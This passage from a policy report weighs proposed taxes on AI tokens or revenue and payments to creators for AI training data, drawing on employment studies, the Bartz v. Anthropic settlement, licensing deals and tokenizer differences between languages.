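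noyb makes the opposite argument, that training without consent favours the companies that have been collecting data for decades. Google, Meta and Microsoft could use all of it, while most European firms have neither the data nor the money to compete. The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms combine personal data across their services, but the Cologne court found that Meta's plan did not breach it.

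Which argument is stronger depends on the data. Many developers can copy public web pages, so requiring consent for those would hurt newcomers most. Only the company that runs a service has its users' private messages and chatbot conversations, so letting it train on them without asking would widen its lead. People also have the strongest reason to expect privacy for this data. Legislators could therefore require consent for private data and allow training on public posts with clear notice and an unconditional right to object. S. 2367 would require consent for both, while the Council's text would put both under legitimate interest and rely on the weighing of interests to distinguish them.

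US statutes normally apply only to conduct after they take effect unless Congress provides otherwise, so S. 2367 would probably not make past training unlawful. Companies that had already trained on the open web would keep an advantage over newcomers, which would have less text to train on.

Rudl reports that the Council wants the Commission to examine whether the data protection duties are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms. Exempting those firms would help newcomers compete, but it would also free them from duties to people like the sister, whose illness is just as private when a small company trains on the post.

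## What a token tax would do to jobs, prices and public revenue

Supporters of a token tax claim that US tax law encourages companies to replace people with machines, and that AI is eroding the wages that most federal revenue depends on. Critics dispute both claims and add that the tax would raise little money and that customers would pay much of it. Economists have measured some of these effects, but mostly for older machines or for the first few years of generative AI.

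### Whether US tax law favours automation

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, calculated effective tax rates, the share of a worker's pay or an investment's return taken in tax after all deductions. They put the rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules explained about half of the fall.

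They then estimated that the best rates for the economy as a whole were about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. With those rates, companies would automate 4% fewer tasks and employ 4% more people. Output would fall little, because machines barely save money on the tasks that would go back to people. If Congress left the other rates alone, the best separate tax on automation would be about 10%. A company would then automate a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than 10%, and employment would rise by 1.14%.

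These estimates describe the tax law of the 2010s. The 2017 reform raised bonus depreciation, the share of equipment's cost that companies can deduct at once, to 100%. That share began to shrink in 2023 and had fallen to 40% by the start of 2025. Congress permanently restored the full deduction in July 2025, so a company that buys servers now gets roughly the tax treatment behind the 5% figure.

The Cato Institute, in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, replies that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%. The statutory rates are consistent with this. A company pays 21% on its profit and a shareholder pays up to 23.8% on the remaining 79%, for a combined 39.8%. The top income tax rate on a salary is 37%, before payroll tax. Cato attributes most of the measured gap between labour and capital tax rates to accounting timing.

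However, companies benefit from taking deductions earlier. A profitable company that deducts $1 million of servers immediately saves $210,000 in tax this year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $181,000 today at an interest rate of 8%. The difference is nearly 3% of the price of the servers. Many shareholders also never pay the second layer of tax, because they are pension funds or charities, or because they hold their shares until they die.

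Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that Acemoglu and colleagues ignore what cashiers do next when they treat a supermarket's self-checkout machines as replacing cashiers without making anyone more productive.

Some evidence on depreciation also favours the critics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which found that US counties whose industries gained more from accelerated depreciation had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment than those that gained less, with no difference in wages. Cheaper equipment seems to have created jobs there, although some may have come from other counties, and little of the equipment was AI. Repeating the comparison for the 2025 change, with data on AI spending, would show whether AI has a different effect.

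### What a small tax would change

Suppose an employer pays a worker $80,000 and owes $6,120 in payroll tax. An AI service could do the same work for $8,000, and a 2% token tax would add $160 if the seller passed on all of it. The employer would pay $86,120 for the worker or $8,160 for the AI, so the tax would not affect the choice.

Without a token tax, the employer saves money by switching to AI whenever the AI costs less than $86,120. With a 2% tax, the AI has to cost less than about $84,400 before tax. The tax would therefore save the job only if the pre-tax cost fell between those two figures.

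Taxing AI spending at 7.65%, the rate the employer pays on wages, would make the tax system neutral, because the employer would switch to AI when it cost less than $80,000, just as it would with no tax on either. Collecting the same sum from the AI bill as from the wage would take a rate of 76.5%. By the neutrality test, the 10% surcharge that Weinberg proposes would more than offset the employer's payroll tax, even though it would collect only $800 from this employer. It would not offset the income and payroll taxes that the worker pays, which Acemoglu and colleagues include in their rate on labour.

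If a 10% tax on automation raises employment by 1.14%, as they estimate, a 3% tax would raise it by about a third of 1%, assuming the effect is proportional. A token tax would probably raise employment by less, because their tax applies only to tasks that people could do about as well, while a token tax would also make AI more expensive for people who use it to do their own jobs better.

### Young workers and the wage base

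The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees between January 2021 and June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, using ratings other researchers had produced with GPT-4, and divided them into five groups.

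Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and pay hardly changed. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

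The pattern fits an AI effect in that employment fell where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, and stayed flat or grew where they use it to help with a task. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies or controlled for remote work. However, it shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the fall.

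French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and companies that use AI intensively employed about as many people as others. If a company of 1,000 people goes from 100 departures and 100 hires a year to 80 of each, it still employs 1,000, but 20 fewer young applicants get jobs there each year.

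Statistics Canada found little sign that AI has affected youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier analysis by the agency's Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a degree, who generally do work that language models affect less. A slower economy could explain the weaker growth in both groups.

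None of these studies shows that AI has reduced total wages. Employment grew by 6% over the period in the whole ADP sample, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. If young workers in exposed jobs earned 2% of all wages (an invented figure), losing 19% of that would reduce total wages by less than 0.4%. The evidence supports concern about people starting their careers, but not yet about payroll tax receipts.

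The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to measure AI's total effect on jobs, partly because few companies use AI heavily. Researchers would need records that link each company's AI spending to its payroll, ideally from cases where some companies got access to AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Otherwise, when a company bought AI because it already planned to cut staff, the AI would appear to have caused the cuts.

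### How far labour's share would have to fall

The think tank ITIF claims that the wage base is safe, and its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall for federal revenue to shrink. It starts with a labour share of 57%, federal revenue of $4.7 trillion and a 17% tax rate on labour income. After a year of average growth, revenue would reach $4.9 trillion if labour's share held steady. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the share would have to drop to about 52% in that year, or to about 21% over ten years. Since the 1950s, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

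The weakness of this test is that it compares later revenue with the number of dollars collected in the first year. ITIF's growth rate of more than 4% a year includes inflation, which also raises the cost of pensions and health care. After ten years at 4.4%, the economy would be 54% larger in dollars, so revenue that stayed at $4.7 trillion would fall from about 17% of GDP to 11%. ITIF counts any revenue above $4.7 trillion as no erosion.

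Even with a smaller shift, in which labour's share of GDP fell by ten points over the decade, revenue would end well above $4.7 trillion, but the government would lose 17% of those ten points. That loss is 1.7% of GDP, or a tenth of its revenue. ITIF also overstates the loss by counting no tax on the income that moves to capital. If that income were taxed at 10%, the loss would be 0.7% of GDP.

Economists also disagree about why labour's share of income has fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share in private business outside farming fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, attributes the decline mainly to growth in housing and self-employment income, not to automation. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of AI, which companies have used widely for only a few years.

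Forecasts differ on how AI will affect federal revenue. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) excerpts a Yale Budget Lab projection by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, in which rapid AI growth adds up to $216 billion a year, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its present share of income. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* warns that revenue is highly vulnerable because 84% of it comes from individual income and payroll taxes. That figure overstates the dependence on wages, since individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains.

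Gordon and Patel describe a study in which federal debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the rich. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* similarly predicts that greater inequality will raise revenue, since people with high incomes pay higher tax rates.

The result depends largely on where the savings from automation go. In the example above, a single worker without children who earns $80,000 generates about $21,010 in federal tax, counting income tax under the 2026 brackets and both halves of payroll tax. Replacing the worker with AI saves the employer $77,960. The table assumes that the worker finds no other job, and it leaves out state taxes, unemployment benefits and the AI company's own profits.

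| What happens to the employer's saving | Federal tax on the saving | Token tax | Net change in federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition passes it to customers as lower prices | $0 | $160 | −$20,850 |
| The company keeps it as profit | $16,370 | $160 | −$4,480 |
| The company pays it out to top-rate shareholders | $31,030 | $160 | +$10,180 |

The first row matches RAND's warning that revenue would suffer most if competition makes AI available at cost. The third row resembles the study that Gordon and Patel describe. In every row the token tax makes almost no difference, because it would take the tax on about 130 such AI bills to replace the revenue from one lost job. A token tax therefore cannot replace taxes on wages while AI is this much cheaper than people. If the worker found a similar job, as ITIF expects most displaced workers to do, the government would lose nothing. Tax records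 that followed displaced workers for several years would show how often that happens, and company accounts would show how much of the saving becomes taxable profit.

### How much money a token tax would raise

The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto reports that Mark Cuban would use the revenue from his proposed token tax to reduce the federal debt, which exceeds $38 trillion. He would need to tax 20 quadrillion tokens to raise $10 billion. That looks reachable at first, since Google alone was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, or 15.6 quadrillion a year.

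But Google's count covers users worldwide and includes text that nobody pays for, such as the AI summaries above its search results. Customers who paid for direct access to its models were using about 7 billion tokens a minute, or 3.7 quadrillion a year. Cuban's tax would have raised $7.8 billion on Google's full count and $1.8 billion on direct sales alone. Token use has grown since then, but the estimate still depends heavily on whether the law covers free services and foreign customers.

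Greg Casar's bill would match Cuban's figure of $10 billion only if the AI industry were far larger. At the bill's lowest rate, 3% of revenue, raising that much would require $333 billion of taxable sales. OpenAI put its annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, which would have produced about $600 million in tax. If all the companies the bill covers together sold ten times as much as OpenAI, the tax would raise about $6 billion.

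If a public job costs $60,000 a year, including health coverage and family leave, the $6 billion would pay for 100,000 jobs. One percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing all of them would cost $102 billion. The bill would raise the tax rate as unemployment rose, but on $200 billion of sales the rate would have to reach 51% to cover that cost. The tax could pay for a modest jobs program now, but it could finance a response to mass unemployment only if AI sales had grown into the trillions by then.

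The Cato Institute argues that taxes on AI capital have the same problem, because the tax base is too small and would shrink in response. It cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. A 3% tax on that would raise $42 billion, less than 1% of federal revenue, even if companies did not cut their spending.

Most AI companies publish only occasional totals of the tokens they process and the money they earn from them. Before setting a rate, Congress could resolve much of the uncertainty about how much a token tax would raise by requiring companies to report both figures to the Treasury for a year, with domestic and foreign customers listed separately.

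### Who would pay

A company that owes a token tax can raise its prices, accept a lower profit or pay its suppliers less. In a competitive market, the share that buyers bear depends on how easily each side can walk away. If s is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price they receive falls by 1%, and d is the percentage by which customers cut purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%, the buyers' share for a small tax is:

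s ÷ (s + d)

If the elasticity of supply (s) is 3 and the elasticity of demand (d) is 1, customers pay 75% of the tax. If d rises to 3, perhaps because customers can easily switch to an open-weight model on their own machines, they pay half. Cuban's exemption for open-source models and personal devices would make switching more attractive, so it would probably increase the share of the tax that AI companies pay and reduce the revenue it raises.

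No one has measured these effects for a token tax, but taxes on digital services give some indication. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on some digital revenues in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its fees to British sellers by 2%. If AI companies passed on a 3% tax in the same way, a $20 subscription would cost 60 cents more. The effect on overall prices would be tiny, since $6 billion is about 0.02% of US output.

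Customers would also use less AI. With full pass-through and a d of 1.5, a 10% tax would cut use by about 13%, so it would raise $8.67 instead of $10 on every $100 of sales before the tax. A 3% tax would cut use by about 4% and raise $2.87 instead of $3. Customers would also lose the benefit of the AI they stopped using.

#### The simulation's case for taxing revenue

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* estimates the effects of much heavier automation. Leonard Wossnig of University College London built a model economy with 2,000 households, one representative company, a government and the rest of the world. Half the workers do routine jobs alongside robots and half do cognitive jobs alongside AI, and machines gradually take over nearly all the tasks in both. A foreign company owns the AI and takes 25% of the value produced in cognitive work as a licence fee. Wossnig calls this rate illustrative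 and bases it on the markups of large companies with valuable intellectual property, since the leading AI companies still lose money.

Once the economy has automated, the licence fee amounts to about 13% of output. Corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the local company deducts the fee from its profit. A 10% levy on the value of AI raises 3.7% of output, and a 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5%. Wossnig varied the fee between 10% and 40%, and the levy always raised more than the robot tax.

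These figures are for a future economy in which AI makes up a much larger share of output than it does today. A 10% tax raises 3.7% of output only if the taxed value is 37% of output, whereas $200 billion of AI sales would be less than 1% of the US economy today. The country in the model also buys its AI from abroad, as Britain does. In countries where the AI's owners live, such as the United States, Wossnig would rely more on taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains.

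Wossnig also tested what would happen if the AI company offered less AI as the tax reduced its profit. Using estimates of how investment responds to cost, he found that output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue was 5% to 25% lower than without this response, but it kept rising with the tax rate up to 40%. He had capped the loss of output in each period, so he could not rule out a rate beyond which revenue falls.

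He would tax revenue instead of tokens because revenue rises and falls with the AI company's pricing power. Suppose a company spends $3 to supply a million tokens and sells them for $4. If it gains enough market power to charge $6, its profit triples from $1 to $3. A 10% revenue tax rises from 40 cents to 60 cents, while Cuban's tax stays at 50 cents. If competitors then force the price down to $3, the revenue tax falls to 30 cents and Cuban's tax remains at 50. The revenue tax is only a rough substitute for a tax on profit, since the company still owes 30 cents when it makes no profit. It would have to raise its price or leave the market, so customers would probably pay most of the tax.

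Dario Amodei's 3% levy and the main measure in Casar's bill are both based on revenue, so Wossnig's argument favours them over Cuban's proposal. The argument does not show whether companies or customers would bear the cost. The first government to tax AI could find out by publishing prices and sales from before and after the tax and comparing them with those in similar countries without one.

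## What training payments would do for creators and for AI developers

If licence fees turned out to be tiny, a training right would do little to help authors or harm developers. The best-known figure is about $3,000 a book, from the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in Bartz. That payment was for piracy, although *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal 2026) treats the figure as "a concrete price" for text used to train Claude. The licences that publishers have sold are a better guide to likely fees, though the evidence from them is patchy.

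### The Bartz settlement

The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement covers 482,460 books, and their owners had claimed 91% by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20. She awarded the lawyers about $101.5 million, a third of what they first requested, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026).

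The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced first payments for the week of November 23, worth about 70% of each award. Faisal puts that instalment at $2,203.56, which implies a total of about $3,150 a book. A writer with a traditional publisher gets half of that by default. The remaining roughly 30% of each award depends on Anthropic's last payment of $450 million, which is due within 30 days of its November share offering, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

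Many authors whose books were pirated will get nothing from the Anthropic settlement. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that as many as seven million works seemed eligible at first. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication and generally before Anthropic downloaded it. Copyright owners of books that don't qualify can still sue, and some have.

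The award is a poor guide to the price of a licence because Anthropic owed nothing for the training itself, which Judge Alsup had ruled lawful. A manager at the German book distributor Bookwire told Publishers Weekly that the money compensated authors for illegal use of the datasets. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

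The size of the settlement came from US damages law, which lets courts award between $200 and $150,000 per work. Courts most often award $750, and the settlement pays about four times that. Because the sum reflects the risks each side faced at trial, an obscure memoir earns as much as a bestseller. Anthropic gained no permission for future use, since the authors gave up only claims about copying before August 25, 2025, and none about what Claude writes. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that the deal does not cap later claims.

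### What licences have paid

HarperCollins made the first such deal by a large trade publisher in 2024. An AI company, reportedly Microsoft, offered $5,000 per book for a selection of nonfiction titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). The licence was for three years. Each book needed its author's consent, and the author and publisher split the money equally. One agent doubted that the three-year term meant much, since nobody can untrain a model.

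That price, $5,000 per title, is higher than the Bartz award, which gives some support to an objector, cited by AI Law Wiki, who argued that settling was cheaper for Anthropic than licensing. But the buyer wanted only selected titles. At the same price, seven million books would cost $35 billion, or nearly $12 billion a year over three years.

How much a book can earn also depends on who is selling. In Kadrey, Meta's expert calculated that a single book changed a model's test performance by less than 0.06%, and Meta argued that no author's book had economic value on its own as training data. But Meta evidently valued the books as a collection, since it went to pirate libraries to get them. An agent for many authors would therefore have a much stronger bargaining position than an author alone, who would be as weak as the illustrator in the earlier example.

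In the United States, the price of a printed copy also limits what companies will pay for training rights. Under the Bartz ruling, a company may buy a book for $20, scan it and train on it. It has no reason to pay $5,000 unless it gets something more, such as clean files, out-of-print books or protection from lawsuits.

News deals usually cover more than training. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes permission to display articles in answers and access to current and archived stories. The deal is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which is about 0.6% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $8.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Smaller publishers get less attention. In AdNews'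 *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian site Man of Many, calls the News Corp deal an exception.

AI companies were still signing such deals in late 2026. Meta signed a multi-year agreement with Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*), and Anthropic signed one with the Associated Press (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). One would expect this if companies think they can train for free and will pay mainly for fresh news and the right to show it. If so, a learnright that covered only training might add little to what news publishers already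 sell.

In music, Universal settled with the AI song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later, but none of the four companies published a price. In 2024, the German collecting society GEMA asked for 30% of an AI music company's net income. That was an opening demand, but it shows how much more owners may ask for when they control most of the material a product needs.

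### A pool of 3% of one company's revenue

Suppose Congress made Anthropic pay 3% of its revenue into a pool for copyright owners. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The pool would be $2.04 billion a year, or $1.84 billion after a 10% administration fee. In the table, the remaining money is split equally among works, and the publisher gets half of each book's payment. The author has written three books, and the publisher owns rights in 50,000.

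| Works sharing the pool | Per work | Author of three books | Publisher of 50,000 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,836 | $2,754 | $45.9m |
| 10 million | $184 | $275 | $4.6m |
| 100 million | $18 | $28 | $459,000 |

One million works is about twice the Bartz list, and ten million is roughly the size of a large pirate library. The bottom row is closer to the result if photographs and news articles also qualified. If the pool paid by length across 15 trillion tokens of training text, a 130,000-token novel would earn about $16 a year.

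In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, full-time authors reported a median income of $10,000 a year from their books. The $275 in the middle row would add less than 3% to that. If five companies of Anthropic's size paid, the total would be about $1,400, which most writers would welcome but would seldom determine whether they wrote another book. The travel guide in the earlier example needed $6,000. Malone and Pasquale's argument about incentives therefore holds only if the pool is limited to fairly few works, the rate is much higher, or AI revenues are much larger. The publisher would receive more because it owns more books, but its $4.6 million is only $92 per book.

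### Whether AI output replaces human work

Payments of this size could replace only a small loss of income, so it matters how much creators are losing. The clearest measurements come from freelance websites. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined nearly 1.4 million job posts published on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared work that AI could easily do, such as writing, with work that depends on manual skills, such as editing video. In the eight months after ChatGPT appeared, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work. Posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators came out.

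The study, published in *Management Science* in 2025, has three limits as a measure of creators' losses. It counts advertised jobs rather than income, and it includes programmers, whom few people mean by "creators". It also predates today's models, which are far better at the same tasks, so current losses could well be larger.

Evidence on finished works is more mixed. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that after an online image marketplace began to admit AI-generated pictures, the number of images for sale rose sharply. Buyers had more choice, but sellers who did not use AI fared worse. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon had roughly tripled since large language models arrived, and that their average quality had fallen.

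More books on sale do not necessarily mean fewer sales for existing authors. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI-generated tracks made up 34% of the music it received daily but only about 0.5% of listening, and that as many as 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory needs evidence that customers choose the new works. To find it, researchers would have to compare human authors' sales over time in genres that AI writes well, such as romance, with their sales in genres it writes badly.

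#### News traffic

News publishers lose readers in a different way, because an AI summary can answer a question before anyone visits the article. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway, so the gap probably overstates the effect somewhat.

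Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found a moderate fall in visits to news sites after August 2024, but no sign yet that publishers were replacing editorial staff. They also compared publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers with those that did not, and found that blocking cost large publishers 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors. If that result holds, publishers that block crawlers may lose more readers than those that allow them, and a legal right to refuse would be worth less to publishers than a right to be paid.

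#### Whether the training causes the loss

Paying a writer for training makes most sense if training on that writer's books is what lets AI compete with them. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested this in 2025. They asked several AI models and writers from leading creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what wrote them.

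When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained an already trained model further, a step called fine-tuning, on the complete works of a single author, and the experts' preference reversed. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were about eight times those of choosing the human one for fidelity to the author's style, and nearly twice for quality of writing. Fine-tuning and producing the text cost a median of $81 per author.

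The experiment used short passages, which are easier to write than novels, and its readers were not spending their own money, but it does weaken one objection to individual rights. Sag argues that leaving one author's novels out of Llama would not have protected her sales. That is plausible for a general model trained on millions of books, but not true for a model fine-tuned on her books alone. She could charge a significant price for a fine-tuning licence, because the company could not replace her work with somebody else's.

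A licensing right would not stop AI models from replacing creators if the developers had paid for the training data. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on openly licensed pictures, works whose copyright had expired and its own stock library. An illustrator who loses commissions to Firefly would have no claim under a learnright unless her pictures were in that library, and then she would get only the licence fee.

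### Training on permitted text

Developers say they need the unlicensed material, and several research groups have tested how much they need. The most restrictive experiment used the Common Pile, a collection that researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and several universities released in June 2025. It holds eight terabytes of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

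The group trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens from it and the other on two trillion. The table compares the one-trillion-token model with Meta's first Llama model, which had the same number of parameters and also trained on about a trillion tokens, but with no such restriction on its sources.

| Test | Comma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 42% | 35% |
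| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 37% | 20% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 63% | 76% |

Comma did better on tasks where training on papers and code helps, and worse on tasks that depend on the sort of text people post on blogs and how-to sites. However, Llama dates from early 2023, and the leading companies now train on far more text than the Common Pile contains. The researchers had to repeat some sources several times just to reach two trillion tokens. No one appears to have published a model of the leading companies' size trained only on permitted text, so the loss in performance at that scale is unknown.

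Leaving out only the sites that have refused reduces model performance much less. Dongyang Fan and colleagues at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on all the web text collected and the other without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. The models in each pair had nearly the same general knowledge, but models trained without the major publishers did worse in biomedicine.

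Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, was trained under the same rule at a much larger scale. Its developers removed text from sites that had opted out, including text collected before the sites did so. This removed about 8% of the English tokens. They trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. On a group of general language tests, the larger version averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8% for Qwen2.5, a slightly larger Chinese model. These comparisons isolate the effect of opt-outs less well than Fan's, because the three models differ in many other ways.

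Fan's result describes a web in which most owners had not yet refused. Developers will lose more by respecting refusals as more owners refuse. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in the year from 2023 to 2024, websites fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% among its most important and actively maintained sources.

Some kinds of work are also more valuable for training than others. Researchers working with the National Library of Norway trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted material from publishers. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse at the tasks tested. A company building a general assistant might therefore pay for newspapers but not novels, while a company selling a tool for writing novels might do the opposite.

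### Whether licensing would concentrate the market

The Justice Department expects licence fees to leave AI training to a few very large companies. Malone and Pasquale expect startups to pay proportionally less than Google or OpenAI, and Eastwood quotes their prediction of "a robust market for learnrights". Neither side has offered much data to support its predictions.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a fee based on revenue would be a minor obstacle to competing at the top. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Paying 3% of that revenue into a pool would have cost it $489 million, about 5% of the computing bill. A newcomer that cannot afford the chips cannot compete at that level, whatever the rules on training. The charge would still have raised Anthropic's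 operating loss from $693 million to nearly $1.2 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports another operating loss in that quarter.

Fixed fees would hurt small developers more than large ones, as the earlier example of a flat $200 million charge showed, and exclusive access would hurt them even more. In 2024, after Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, Reddit blocked search engines that had no such agreement, and new Reddit posts stopped appearing in Google's rivals, such as Bing.

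The GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, is a rough precedent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers within a week, and the market became 17% more concentrated, as sites dropped small suppliers first and Google gained share. The effect faded by the end of that year. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR imposed legal risk rather than a fee, but a training law with heavy penalties would impose both. At $3,000 a book, a startup that had wrongly used 100,000 registered books would owe $300 million, enough to close most young companies.

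In music, startups have been able to get licences. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a collective licence for AI music companies that combines fees with a share of revenue, and its first customer was a startup. Two months later Klay, also a startup, obtained licences from all three major record companies. But those three companies control most recorded music, so a newcomer needs only a few agreements. A developer of language models would need far more without licensing agents or a statutory licence. Licensing also gives the owners influence over the products. After settling with Universal, Udio stopped letting customers download the songs they had made.

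The effect on competition therefore depends largely on the form of the fee. Competition authorities could learn more by obtaining the existing contracts in confidence, comparing the share of revenue that large and small developers pay, and checking how many contracts are exclusive. If small developers pay a higher share, or owners will not sell to them, the Justice Department's fear would be justified for voluntary deals, and a law would need to require open terms and fees based on revenue. Music will provide another test over the next few years, as startups with licences either survive alongside Google's music models or sell themselves to the record companies.

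## Counting tokens and collecting the tax across borders

A token tax would be difficult to collect because governments would struggle to measure token use and to reach whoever owes the money. Taxing a percentage of AI sales instead would avoid most of the measurement problems, because tax offices already know how to check what a customer paid. But it would not help with companies that run their own models, and it would resemble the digital services taxes that have drawn tariff threats from the United States.

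### Why token counts differ

Developers build a tokenizer by running a program over a large collection of text and giving the most frequent strings of letters their own tokens. English usually makes up much of the collection, so a common English word gets a single token while a Khmer word may need many.

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), the commentator David Friedman objected to Mark Cuban's proposed tax because token counts vary by language. He argued that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English and that some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. A fixed charge per token would therefore favour some providers over others for reasons unrelated to any harm from AI.

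Friedman's figure for Mandarin is too high for current tokenizers. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Chinese took 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens as English on three tokenizers from 2023, but only 0.84 to 1.13 times as many on three from 2024. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran translated news articles through seven current tokenizers and found that Chinese took between 5% fewer and 40% more tokens than English. Friedman may have had tokens per character in mind, which *M-GATE* (2026), a comparison of language models across many languages, puts at 2.5 to 4.7 times the English figure for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so the same content needs fewer characters.

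The figure for less common languages probably comes from a 2023 study by Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues, which found that token counts differed by up to 15 times between languages. Khmer still comes close, taking 14.3 times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, though only 2.4 times as many on Google's Gemma 3. In Câmara's tests, Amharic took 10 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and 6.8 times as many on its 2024 one.

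Friedman's argument still holds after these corrections because it depends on differences between providers, and those remain large. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi takes 1.8 times as many tokens as English on one of Mistral's tokenizers and 4.8 times as many on the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers can also do a lot to narrow the gap. When Serval trained small tokenizers on English alone, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. Making a quarter of the training text French cut the ratio to 1.17.

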